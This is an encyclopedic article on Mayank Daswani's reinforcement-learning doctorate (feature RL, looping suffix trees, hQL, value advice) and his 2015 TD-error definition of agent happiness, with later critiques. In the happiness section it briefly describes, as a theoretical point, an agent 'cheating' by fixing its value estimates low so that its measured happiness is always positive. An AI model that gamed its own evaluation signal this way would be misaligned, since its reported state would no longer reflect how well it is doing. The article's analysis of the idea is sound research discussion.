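# Mayank Daswani: doctoral work on feature reinforcement learning and later career

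## Who is Mayank Daswani, and what problem did his doctorate take up?

Mayank Daswani is a machine learning researcher who did his doctorate in Marcus Hutter's group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra and later published on artificial intelligence for health. His doctorate was on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program called an "agent" learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. In his thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, Daswani set out to build versions of Hutter's "feature reinforcement learning" agents that would work in practice in larger environments and in more kinds of environment.

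Daswani wrote the papers behind the thesis with Hutter and Peter Sunehag, and they came out between 2012 and 2014. Three are research papers, on memory, Q-learning and learning from an adviser. The fourth is a short survey, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, which lists all three authors at ANU's Research School of Computer Science. Daswani wrote a 2015 paper with Jan Leike on what happiness might mean for an RL agent, and a 2016 paper with Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and Hutter on agents that can modify themselves. In an ANU doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike thanks Daswani, Everitt and Filan as fellow students and Hutter as supervisor. ANU's repository entry for Daswani's thesis gives no date or supervisor, but the abstract covers the subjects of all three research papers, so the thesis is probably no earlier than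 2014.

The *Mayank Daswani* author page on dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists nothing between 2016 and 2023. From 2023 it lists four more papers, mostly on health. The best known is a 2025 paper from Microsoft AI on medical diagnosis with language models.

Only that one author page links the Canberra student to the health researcher, and bibliographies sometimes merge people who share a name. *Mayank Daswani*, a page on the aggregator CSAuthors, has much the same list and adds an ORCID number (a permanent identifier for researchers), but it isn't independent support because aggregators draw on other databases. Still, a false match seems unlikely, since the name is uncommon and both sets of papers are about machine learning. Neither page gives an employer. The newest papers on them date from June and July 2025, and his position since then is unclear.

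### States, values and the trouble with observations

An RL agent repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. The agent's history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far.

Most of the theory relies on the convenient assumption that the current state and the chosen action are enough to predict the next state and reward. An environment where this holds is called a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter (2009) gives the example of chess against an opponent with fixed habits, where only the current board position matters, not how it came about.

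In an MDP the agent can attach a value to each state. The value is the expected sum of future rewards from there, discounted, so that a reward k steps further off counts for γ^k as much, with γ a little below 1. A Q-value is the same quantity for a state and a first action. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) has only to take the action with the highest one. Q-learning is a standard way to find them. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent makes the update

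Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where α is a small learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ open in the new state. The bracket is the temporal difference (TD) error: what the agent got plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. Because of the maximum, the estimates move toward the values of the best policy even while the agent follows another one, say by trying actions at random.

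All this requires the agent to revisit the same states many times. The agent can store one number for each state and action in a small MDP, but in a large one it needs function approximation, which estimates values from a weighted set of features.

But an observation is not always a state. *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) includes a standard example, the Tiger problem, among its test cases. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent may open either door or listen. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, and finding the tiger gives −100. Opening a door ends the episode, and the tiger goes behind a random door for the next one.

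Opening a door without listening is worth 5 − 50 = −45 on average. After one listen, the agent can pick the right door with probability 0.85, which is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, so it still shouldn't open. If it listens again and hears the same side, the probability that both sounds were correct is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening is worth about +6.7. If the second sound contradicts the first, the probability of picking the right door returns to 0.5.

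If the agent treats the latest sound as its state, "heard the tiger on the left" covers two different cases. Opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 on average after a first listen, but gains 6.7 after a second listen that agrees with the first. The agent has only one Q-value for that action in both cases. More training cannot fix this, because the agent has to remember what happened one step earlier to tell the cases apart.

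The Tiger problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which an underlying MDP exists but the agent cannot see which state it is in. An agent that knew the rules could compute its belief about the tiger from the history, as above, and use that belief as its state, but a learning agent does not know the rules at first. Hutter notes that even when the rules are known, finding the best action in a general POMDP is computationally intractable.

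### Hutter's proposal

Hutter proposed building states from the history instead of trying to recover the hidden states. Feature reinforcement learning (FRL), which he also called ΦMDP, searches for a feature map φ, a function that assigns each history to one of a modest number of states. For chess, φ can return the current observation. For a moving object whose position the agent sees, the last two observations are enough, since together they give position and velocity. A map that returns the whole history is always sufficient, but it is nearly always useless because no history occurs twice, so the agent can't learn from repetition.

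Before 2009 choosing φ was largely the designer's job. Hutter wanted a criterion that an agent could compute from its own experience. One takes a candidate φ and translates the history into a sequence of states, actions and rewards. One then asks how many bits it would take to write down the states and rewards, given the actions, using a code that is efficient if the sequence really comes from an MDP. The price of the map is

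Cost(φ) = CL(states given actions) + CL(rewards given states and actions) + CL(φ)

where CL is code length. The last term penalises complicated maps, and Hutter allows the agent to drop it if all the candidates are simple. Observations do not appear in the formula at all, except through the states that φ makes of them. That was deliberate: a robot that drives a car has no use for an exact prediction of every pixel.

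The first two terms come from counting. For each state and action, the agent lists the states that followed. If the list has n entries drawn from m possible states, its code length is

n·H + ½(m − 1)·log n

where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies (zero if the same state always follows, higher the more mixed the list) and logarithms are to base 2. The first part pays for the data and the second for writing down the frequencies themselves. Summing over all states and actions gives CL for the states. The rewards work the same way, with one list for each combination of state, action and next state.

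Hutter tests the criterion on a tiny world in which the agent has only one action. Observations are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so it takes the values 0 to 3. The candidate maps keep the last k flips. Two are obviously what one needs. Putting a history of 1,000 steps into Hutter's formulas gives these lengths in bits:

| Flips kept | States | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
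|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,716 | 143 | 1,859 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,463 | 238 | 3,701 |

With a single state there is nothing to write down about states, but every reward comes as a surprise and costs about two bits. With four states the rewards follow exactly from the state. More states than that predict the rewards no better, and the agent must now estimate a separate set of frequencies for each of them from fewer and fewer examples. At 32 states the bill is higher than for no memory at all. (With a long enough history the four-state map wins by an ever larger margin over the smaller ones, since its cost grows by one bit a step and theirs by two.)

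There are far too many maps to try them all, so the agent searches by starting from one and changing it at random, either splitting a state in two or merging states. It keeps the new map if the cost falls. If the cost rises by d bits, it still keeps the new map with probability 2^(−d), to avoid getting stuck. Once it has a map, the agent estimates the transition probabilities and rewards of the resulting MDP and solves for the best action. To make itself explore, it adds an imaginary state with a very high reward and treats every rarely tried action as having some chance of reaching it.

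The table shows why the search is hard. To get from no memory to two flips by splitting, the agent must first pass through a map that keeps one flip, and that map needs 21 bits more than the starting map. At 1,000 steps, the rule above accepts such a move about once in two million attempts. Hutter meant his random search as a simple, concrete first version, and he thought the hard part would be inventing good ways to propose maps.

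### The agent Daswani inherited, and its rival

Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter implemented the proposal and were the first to test it experimentally. They used suffix trees, which they call context trees, as the maps. A suffix tree defines the state by the most recent observations (and here actions too), and some branches include more of the history than others. In the Tiger problem, for example, the state can depend on only the last event if that was the opening of a door, and on several events if it was a sound.

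The number of such trees grows very quickly with the number of past steps they cover. By Nguyen and colleagues' recursion, an environment with three actions and two observations has 5 trees covering at most one step, 15,877 covering at most two, and more than 10^25 covering at most three. They restricted the search to trees in which the current state, next action and next observation determine the next state. They also ran ten searches in parallel, some more likely than others to accept a worse tree, and let neighbouring searches swap trees.

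They also changed the cost, giving the rewards nine times the weight of the states and cutting the penalty for recording frequencies to a tenth. They did this to widen the gap between good and bad maps. In the toy world above, the maps that keep zero, one and two flips now cost about 1,801, 1,003 and 105. The cost falls at each step instead of rising first, so a search can reach the two-flip map by accepting only improvements.

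The full agent first takes 5,000 random actions, searches for a tree that scores well on that history, computes starting Q-values from the estimated MDP, and then continues with ordinary Q-learning. On the Tiger problem, the agent settled on a tree with 39 states. Its average reward was positive after 5,000 steps, whereas U-Tree, a suffix-tree method from the 1990s, took 50,000.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the agent's learned policy as listening twice, opening a door if the sounds agree, and otherwise listening once more and going with the majority. They call this policy optimal, but by their own payoffs it can't quite be. After a two-to-one majority, the probability that the majority is right is back to 0.85, and opening a door then loses 6.5 on average. An agent that keeps listening until one side leads by two earns about 1.08 a step, against about 0.33 for the majority rule. The agent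 had still learned the important point, not to open a door after only one sound.

The rival was MC-AIXI-CTW, which came partly from the same group. It approximates AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that assumes only that some computer program generates its environment. AIXI considers every program that fits the history so far and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that simple explanations count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures up to some horizon. Nobody can run AIXI, because it has to consider all programs. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaced the set of all programs with a weighted mixture of all suffix trees up to a chosen depth, which context tree weighting (CTW) can compute efficiently. They replaced the set of all futures with a random sample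 simulated from the mixture (the Monte Carlo, or MC, part), with more simulations spent on the branches that looked promising.

Both agents use suffix trees, but MC-AIXI-CTW uses a mixture of them, while the FRL agent picks one and looks up a Q-value. The mixture has two theoretical advantages. Its prediction error stays within a bound set by the best model in it, and the agent's planning accounts for uncertainty about the model. In their survey, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter give the drawback that MC-AIXI-CTW has no explicit policy and must run a fresh batch of simulations every time it acts. On the Tiger problem, the FRL agent matched the rewards of MC-AIXI-CTW from step 10,000 on. Nguyen and colleagues report that it was competitive across their four small test domains while using less time and memory.

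This was an encouraging result on very small problems. A suffix tree can only take in older observations by growing deeper, so a clue from fifty steps ago needs a branch fifty steps deep, and the search has to find every split along the way. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) start from this weakness in *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees*, a paper for a 2012 workshop. Large observation spaces are the other obvious problem, since every split on an observation creates a branch for each possible value.

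The cost function had a less visible fault. Hutter already suspected that it penalized large state spaces too heavily, because it counts the bits needed to code the states when only the rewards matter, and he sketched a version that averages the states out. *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning* (2013), again by Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, takes the objection further. With the maps that people used in practice, including suffix trees, different observation sequences give different state sequences. Coding the states therefore means coding the observations, relevant or not, so the agent again has to predict the pixels that Hutter had wanted it to ignore.

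## What did his thesis add to feature reinforcement learning?

Daswani started with memory. The usual test of long memory in RL is the T-maze, where the agent sees a signal at the entrance, walks down a uniform corridor, and must turn left or right at the end depending on the signal. Bakker's *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* used the task to test an agent with an LSTM, a neural network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) describes a version in which the correct turn earns a reward of 4 and the wrong one −1. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that ordinary Q-learning fails at this task because the junction looks the same whichever signal came first.

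### Looping suffix trees

A plain suffix tree can solve the T-maze in principle. To find its state, the agent starts at the root, follows the branch for the latest observation, then the branch for the one before, and so on down to a leaf. With a corridor of 50 squares and four possible observations (two signals, corridor, junction), the tree needs 52 splits and has 157 states. Finding this tree is an even bigger problem than its size. None of the first 51 splits improves the choice at the junction, so nothing guides a search that makes one split at a time toward the full tree.

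In a looping suffix tree, some branches lead back to an earlier node. Suppose the corridor branch below the junction node leads back to the junction node. At the junction, the agent looks one step back in its history, finds "corridor", returns to the same node, and repeats this until it reaches the signal. It ends at one leaf for a left signal and at another for a right one. A second loop at the root does the same while the agent is still in the corridor. Four states are then enough (either signal, at the junction or before it), however long the corridor is. But the loops don't record how many steps the agent has taken, which would matter if it had to turn after exactly 50.

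*Looping Suffix Tree-Based Inference of Partially Observable Hidden State* had already used looping suffix trees for deterministic POMDPs, and proved that a finite representation of the history always captures the hidden state in them. Daswani and colleagues added the trees to the FRL agent of Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, which doesn't need a deterministic environment. They report that the new agent matched the old one's results where a short memory is enough, and outperformed LSTM-based methods on the T-maze. In the thesis, Daswani calls the T-maze results the best existing ones on that task and also reports "good results" on larger problems that need long memory.

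The T-maze suits the method unusually well because its corridor is a long run of identical observations, which a loop can skip, while an LSTM has to learn what to keep and what to ignore. The first version of the LSTM agent handled corridors of up to 70 steps, and a reimplementation with an improved network handled much longer ones.

### Choosing a map by its Q-values

The next change was to the cost function. In *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter call their new agent hQL. For each candidate map φ, hQL runs Q-learning over the stored history, using the states that φ produces, and computes

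Cost(φ) = ½ Σ Δₜ² + (β/2)·|S|·|A|·log₂ n

where Δₜ is the TD error at step t, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, n is the length of the history and β is a constant that the designer sets. The first term is small if the agent's value estimates are seldom far off. The second is a charge for every Q-value in the table.

This cost allows smaller maps because two situations can have the same value and still lead to different futures. Majeed and Hutter, in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, later gave an example with four observations and only one action. With γ = 0.9 it works out as follows:

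| Observation | Reward | Next observation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | B or C, equally likely | 4.74 |
| B | 0.76 | A or D, equally likely | 5.26 |
| C | 0 | always B | 4.74 |
| D | 1 | always A | 5.26 |

A map that merges A with C and B with D loses information about what happens next. With a long history, Hutter's code-length cost is about 0.67 bits a step for the four-state map and 1.58 for the two-state map, so the four-state map is selected under that cost. But merging doesn't change the values, so the TD errors don't change either. The first term of hQL's cost therefore stays the same while the penalty halves, and the two-state map has the lower total.

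On the Tiger problem, β was 1.5 and the history grew to 10,200 steps, so each state adds 0.75 × 3 × 13.3, or about 30, to the cost. Going from three states (the last observation) to seven (the last two sounds) adds about 120, and the first term has to fall by more than that to make up for it. With three states, the agent has to use the same estimate for opening a door after one listen, which is worth −6.5, and after two that agree, which is worth +6.7. If both cases are equally common, the estimate is off by 6.6 each time, which adds about 22 to the cost whenever the agent opens a door after a sound. Six such openings are enough to outweigh the added cost of the four extra states.

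The trade-off depends on the units of reward, though. Multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply the first term by a hundred and leave the penalty unchanged. The authors tuned β for each problem, using 0.02 for the Cheese Maze, their other small test. They suspected that the right value depends on how random the environment is.

They also sketch an argument that hQL will eventually choose a map with the smallest achievable error if the agent's experience settles into stable frequencies. They say their own agent cannot guarantee this, because its policy keeps changing along with its map.

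The new cost also works without a table. The agent can estimate each Q-value as a weighted sum of k features of the history, and the penalty becomes (β/2)·k·log₂ n. The code-length cost has no easy equivalent because it counts transitions between states. This version, called FAhQL, uses yes-or-no features such as "the observation before last was a sound on the left". Its search adds or removes one feature at a time instead of starting from a huge set and pruning it. For Tiger, FAhQL found five useful features: whether the last observation was left, right or an opened door, and whether the one before was left or right. With one weight per feature for each action, that makes 15 numbers, against 21 for the seven-state tree. The weighted sum can't match the values in all seven states exactly, but it only has to give the best action the highest value. Q-learning can diverge when it uses function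 approximation, but it didn't in these experiments.

### Tiger, Cheese Maze and Pocman

On the small problems, each agent had 30 runs. Each run began with 200 random steps and continued for 100 rounds of 100 steps. The agent could change its map between rounds.

hQL, FAhQL and the older code-length agent performed about equally well on the Tiger problem. hQL and the code-length agent, which both use suffix trees, ended up with seven states, so the new cost function didn't find a smaller tree. Only FAhQL produced a smaller model, usually with 15 to 18 weights but occasionally with as many as 24.

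The "optimal" policy plotted for comparison, which listens until the last two sounds agree, gets an average reward of about 0.67 per step. Listening until one side has been heard two more times than the other gets 1.08. A seven-state tree cannot represent this better rule, because the sequence left, right, right leads to the same state as right, right at the start.

The agents differed more clearly on the Cheese Maze, where several squares look the same. An agent loses 1 for each move and 10 for hitting a wall, and gains 10 for finding the cheese. hQL learned fastest, and the code-length agent caught up only in the last few rounds. hQL's best map had 16 states, or 64 Q-values, while FAhQL generally used 36 weights. Rewards sometimes dropped suddenly when an agent switched to a new map and didn't yet know how to act in the new states.

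Pocman, a partially observable version of Pac-Man, is far larger. At each step the agent receives 16 bits about nearby walls, food and ghosts. That allows 65,536 different observations, and a suffix tree that splits on whole observations would need a branch for each. FAhQL used single bits from the last four observations as features instead. The authors compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW:

| Agent | Cores | Memory (GB) | Hours | Steps |
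|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96-bit | 8 | 32 | 60 | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48-bit | 8 | 14.5 | 49.5 | 350,000 |
| FAhQL | 1 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 350,000 |

FAhQL used about a thirty-sixth of the memory of the 48-bit agent and about a third of the time, running on one core instead of eight. The paper's conclusion gives the memory figure as a twentieth, which doesn't match its table. FAhQL also needed far less experience than CTMRL, an earlier FRL agent from the same group, which took 100 million steps on Pocman.

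The evidence on rewards is weaker. The authors could do only one run, and the 96-bit MC-AIXI-CTW ran out of memory after 100,000 steps, so they compared hQL with a reduced version that remembers two past steps and plans two ahead. The reduction may not have hurt its performance, since the authors think a short memory can even help on this game. They call the rewards "comparable". A year later, in the survey, Daswani and colleagues wrote that hQL had "outperformed" MC-AIXI-CTW on Pocman, but they cited only the 2013 paper. Daswani also claims better performance in his thesis abstract, without giving figures. "Comparable" is the safer description of the 2013 rewards, and hQL's clear advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources.

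### Learning from an adviser

Both changes help an agent that has already seen enough of its environment to judge a map. Seeing enough is difficult in a very large environment. The agent needs to explore systematically to find a good representation, but without one it can't tell which situations it has already explored.

Daswani changed the setting so that, during a training phase, the agent can query an oracle for the value of any action in any state. The agent no longer has to explore to learn these values. It only has to find a compact function that reproduces them, which is an ordinary regression problem.

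*Reinforcement learning with value advice* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2015), a paper for a 2014 conference, presents an algorithm called RLAdvice, which is based on DAgger, an algorithm for learning by imitation. An expert rarely makes mistakes, so its example games don't show how to recover from them, and a learner that makes one soon reaches situations it has no examples of. DAgger deals with this by repeatedly letting the learner act, asking the expert about the situations the learner reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. RLAdvice replaces DAgger's expert, which supplies only the correct action, with an oracle that supplies values, from which the learner can also work out how bad each mistake would be.

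The authors used UCT, the simulation-based planner inside MC-AIXI-CTW, as an oracle. They tested the method in the Arcade Learning Environment, which runs Atari 2600 games in an emulator. UCT is slow because it estimates the value of a move by playing out many continuations in the emulator. The learned policy can play without simulation.

Part of the motive, according to the survey, was that earlier tests in this environment had found a large gap between UCT and agents that learned with linear function approximation. Either the features were too crude to represent good play, or the learning algorithms were failing to use them. Regression on UCT's values can help separate these explanations because it removes most of the difficulty of learning from rewards. In early experiments, Daswani and colleagues used support vector machines, which are more flexible than linear regression, and made UCT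 play badly some of the time so that the data would include mistakes. The fit was good, which suggested that the features might not be the problem. They treated this result cautiously because a good fit to the training data doesn't guarantee good play, and a linear function is less expressive than a support vector machine.

The thesis version of the agent used linear functions. Daswani and colleagues tested RLAdvice on three games and presented the results as evidence that it works. But the method only postpones the exploration problem. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no emulator to query, and UCT's outputs are estimates from a limited number of simulations.

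### What remained unsolved, and what came next

Daswani ends his thesis abstract with two major problems that remain in FRL: the need for a random search and the need to store the whole history uncompressed. The two are connected because a new map assigns new states to old observations, so the agent has to keep those observations and rerun Q-learning on them to evaluate the map. On Tiger, hQL could try ten maps in each round. Over 100 rounds, it would then reprocess about five million steps to learn from some 10,000, even with a single pass for each map, and the experiments used several. The Pocman experiments reduced this computation by keeping only about the latest 100,000 steps and making a single pass.

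Deep learning soon became the dominant approach to Atari games. DeepMind's DQN combined Q-learning with a deep neural network that learned features from the screen. Its map from histories to states was simple and fixed, keeping only the last four frames. It learned the features by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights at once in a direction that reduces the error, whereas an FRL agent changes one feature at random and checks whether the change helped. But researchers later got results competitive with DQN's from linear features by including some of the assumptions built into the network's structure.

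Hutter's group continued to develop the theory. In 2014, Hutter showed that a map can be good enough without producing an MDP, as long as its states can approximately represent the solution (summarised in his *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*). Majeed and Hutter then proved that Q-learning converges to the correct Q-values if any two histories with the same state also have the same optimal Q-values. The proof requires bounded rewards and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The condition on optimal Q-values is also necessary, since a state's single Q-value for an action can't be correct for two histories with different values. The merged map in the example above meets this condition.

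This result supports the idea behind hQL. The 2013 paper analysed hQL's cost function on the assumption that φ produces an MDP, whereas the theorem requires only equal Q-values, which is a weaker condition. But the theorem assumes a fixed map, while hQL keeps changing its map. Majeed and Hutter leave open how to learn a suitable one.

Majeed took up that question in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), another ANU thesis under Hutter. Majeed calls the framework "abstraction reinforcement learning" and mostly proves what an agent can achieve once it has a suitable map. One late chapter collects ideas for finding such maps, including a version of the description-length principle behind Hutter's original cost. The same year, Majeed and Hutter showed that an agent can break a choice among many actions into a series of two-way choices. According to the abstract that Hutter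 reproduces, the upper bound on the number of states then grows logarithmically instead of exponentially with the number of actions.

The recent work closest to the looping suffix tree is *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, which describes two algorithms that learn a finite automaton from recorded data. Both found the best policy on the T-maze, which researchers still use. An older automaton learner, Flex-Fringe, missed the maze's long-term dependency.

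Other recent tests use neural networks. *Memo* (2025) stretched the task to 10,000 steps because purely recurrent networks were expected to struggle to learn to retain the clue that long. *Decision Titan* (2026) used a much shorter maze, where the clue was six steps back and the models could see only the last five. A standard Decision Transformer, which chooses actions by predicting the next item in a sequence, failed for the same reason a shallow suffix tree would. A version with an added long-term memory solved the maze.

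## What did he and his coauthors argue about happiness and self-modification?

Daswani had earlier used the TD error to choose feature maps. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015), he and Jan Leike, who contributed equally, proposed the TD error as a definition of happiness. They asked what it would mean for an RL agent to be happy, and left aside whether the agent consciously experiences anything.

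### Happiness as a TD error

They wanted a measure of happiness with four properties. Rescaling the rewards, such as by doubling them all or adding 5 to each, shouldn't affect it, because the agent still faces the same problem. It should depend only on information the agent has, allow comparisons between agents, and match data on human happiness.

Reward itself fails the first test. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the best actions best by the same margin, yet an agent whose happiness was its reward would suddenly be much happier. Daswani and Leike treat reward as the counterpart of pleasure, and define happiness at each step as

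r + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h)

where h is the history before the step, h′ is the history after it, and V̂ is the agent's own estimate of the value. The agent is happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative.

They split this into two parts. The "payout" is the reward minus the reward the agent expected. The "good news" is how much more promising the future looks than the agent expected. In their example, an airline passenger gets a free drink just as the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The payout is positive but the news is terrible, so overall she is unhappy. If she had already expected a crash, the announcement would change little and she would be happy about the drink.

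Either part can be positive because of luck or because the agent was too pessimistic. Luck averages out, and pessimism disappears as the agent learns, so an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. This is because the true value of a history is the average of r + γV(h′) over everything that might happen next, so subtracting V(h) leaves an average of zero. Daswani and Leike connect this to the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of people to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. They admit that it doesn't explain why the usual level differs from person to person.

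The scaling property holds only in part. If every reward r becomes cr + d, with c positive, the values eventually adapt to cV + d/(1 − γ). The new happiness is then

cr + d + γ(cV′ + d/(1 − γ)) − (cV + d/(1 − γ)) = c(r + γV′ − V)

The d terms cancel, but happiness is multiplied by c, so its size changes while its sign stays the same. The authors admit that the definition therefore fails the requirement about comparing agents. If one agent has a happiness of 10 and another has 5, we can't tell which is happier. One agent can evaluate the other's experience with its own value function, which the authors liken to putting yourself in someone else's shoes. But two agents with different expectations can then each conclude that the other is happier.

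Daswani and Leike use a two-state example to show why the most pessimistic agent need not be the happiest, even though low expectations can lead to pleasant surprises. The discount factor γ is 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or move to the second state for a reward of −1. In the second state, it can collect a reward of 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent that starts with a slightly negative estimate for moving never tries it, so its happiness stays at zero. A slightly optimistic agent moves, and its happiness is about −1 on that step and about +2 on the next.

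The paper plots an example in which the optimist learns at a rate of 0.1. Its estimate for the second state climbs from about 0 to the true value of 4, and its happiness falls by 5% a step, from 2 to 1.9 to 1.8 and so on, although the reward stays at 2. Summed over all steps, its happiness comes to about 40, which is the change in the estimate divided by the learning rate. An agent that learned ten times more slowly would total about 400 from the same rewards. This is a problem for adding up happiness over a lifetime, and the authors say it is arguable whether the optimist is happier overall.

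An agent's happiness also depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose a Q-learning agent has learned the best policy's values in the example, 1 for the first state and 4 for the second, but stays in the first state just to explore. Its happiness is 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with optimal values can never have positive expected happiness, whatever policy it follows. They conclude that agents using SARSA, which learns the values of the policy the agent actually follows, are happier on average than Q-learning agents.

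An agent could also cheat by fixing its value estimate below the smallest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. Its happiness would then be positive at every step, but it would have no basis for choosing between actions. Daswani and Leike therefore suggest taking the learning algorithm as given and asking which environment would make it happy.

### The test on human data

For the comparison with people, they used data that Robb Rutledge and colleagues had collected with a smartphone game. Players made 30 choices between a guaranteed number of points and a 50–50 gamble, and rated their happiness after every two or three choices. Daswani and Leike dropped the 762 players whose ratings never varied after the first one, leaving 17,658 of the original 18,420.

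They had to guess how players form expectations, so they assumed that a player judges the current choice correctly and expects later ones to yield the average of the outcomes so far. The predicted rating is a sum of past TD errors, with older errors discounted at whatever rate gives the highest correlation for that player.

| Model | Mean correlation with ratings | Median R² |
|---|---|---|
| TD error | 0.56 | 0.27 |
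| TD error, with losses weighted more than gains | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Rutledge and colleagues' model | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Reward alone | 0.59 | 0.35 |

The authors call this result inconclusive. A choice was worth 5.5 points on average, while a player could win or lose up to 220, so the reward and the reward minus its expectation were nearly equal. In their favour, they derived their model before seeing the data, whereas Rutledge and colleagues fitted three weights to human data, though the version that weights losses more heavily uses settings from Rutledge's group. Still, the test gives no reason to prefer the TD error to plain reward, which did slightly better.

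### The moral motive, and PETRL

Daswani and Leike had a moral reason for defining happiness. If algorithms can suffer, they write, people need a general theory of algorithms' happiness to work out how to treat them. They cite Nick Bostrom's worry that a superintelligent system might contain subroutines that suffer. They also cite Brian Tomasik, who argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) that even present-day RL agents, which are much simpler, have a very small but nonzero ethical importance. Daswani and Leike describe their theory as very preliminary.

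The paper credits support from People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners (PETRL). The EA Forum's *People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners*, a topic page on a discussion site for effective altruists, lists both authors among the group's founders, along with Daniel Filan, Buck Shlegeris and others. It also reports that Tomasik's paper inspired the group, which was most active in 2014 and 2015. In *What ever happened to PETRL*, matthew.vandermerwe (2019) asked about the group, which seemed to have been mainly a website. A commenter replied that, as of mid-2017, its latest blog post was from December 2015, and that a promised interview never appeared. Neither page describes what Daswani did in the group beyond helping to found it.

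### Later evidence and objections

Rutledge later helped run an experiment that could separate explanations the smartphone game could not. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet repeatedly on one of two racing cars. The screen showed each car's prize, which was random, but players had to learn each car's chance of winning from the results.

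The design separates two kinds of surprise. A reward prediction error is the points won minus the points expected, which Daswani and Leike call payout. A probability prediction error is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the estimated chance of winning, whatever the prize. Probability errors explained 50% of the variation in players' ratings, on average, when the chances were fixed, and 44% when they switched every 20 races. Reward errors explained 38% and 39%, respectively.

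This counts against the payout half of the definition, at least in this task. Blain and Rutledge did not test anything like the good-news half. They also expect reward errors to matter when people have to learn how large the rewards are, so this does not rule out the broader idea that happiness follows a learning signal.

Blain and Rutledge's best models are harder to reconcile with Daswani and Leike's account. The fit rose to 58% and 62% when they let the estimated chance of winning raise happiness in its own right. On that model, a player who knows the odds is happier, on average, betting on a car that wins 80% of the time than on one that wins 20%, whereas Daswani and Leike's informed agent would average zero happiness with either car. A model that counted only wins and losses, without expectations, fit about as well (57% and 63%).

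Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked why satisfaction should depend on expectations. They trained Q-learning agents on a reward with up to three weighted parts: the actual reward, the reward minus the agent's current Q-value for the action (much like a TD error without the future-value term), and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. In one small grid world, the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents trained only on the actual reward collected about 840 units of it, agents trained only on the expectation part collected 1,483, and agents trained on expectations and aspirations together collected 2,846. The last group soon lowered their value estimates for places that fell short of the aspiration level, so they moved on and explored.

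Daswani and Leike wrote that an agent trying to maximise its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner. Dubey and colleagues' agents do something close to that, and they do better at the real task because the designer has tuned the weights for it. The agents are also less happy, but only because Dubey and colleagues assume that happiness is this adjusted reward, an assumption they had no human ratings to check. *Subjective functions* (2025) takes the idea further, with agents that choose their own goals by the prediction error they expect. It describes this scheme as hard to game by self-deception, which was the problem with the deliberate pessimist, but does not yet offer a complete algorithm.

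Recent writers on AI welfare have returned to the TD error and reintroduced the question of consciousness. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas (2025) argues that if RL agents have experiences, similar mental states bring similar experiences, and TD errors do for an agent what dopamine does in the brain, then positive TD errors might feel like whatever people feel when their dopamine rises. In later slides of the same title, Thomas raises two objections. First, neuroscientists associate dopamine with wanting things more than with liking them. Second, a programmer can add a constant to every TD error the agent stores, then subtract it whenever the agent uses one. The agent learns and acts exactly as before, but the total of its stored TD errors can be as high as the programmer likes.

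The second objection seems to me the more serious one for anyone who wants to measure welfare, and Daswani and Leike's own scaling result supports it. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 makes a happy agent 1,000 times happier, though its situation is no better.

Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, makes the much bolder claim that the felt quality of experience, good or bad, is identical to prediction error relative to a goal. Berg answers the point about dopamine by treating wanting and liking as two kinds of evaluation, each with its own kind of feeling. But Berg also says that an agent still feels bad when it receives a large penalty it fully expected. The TD error is then about zero, so Berg's quantity can't be quite the same as the TD error. Daswani and Leike can describe this case more easily, as low pleasure with neutral happiness.

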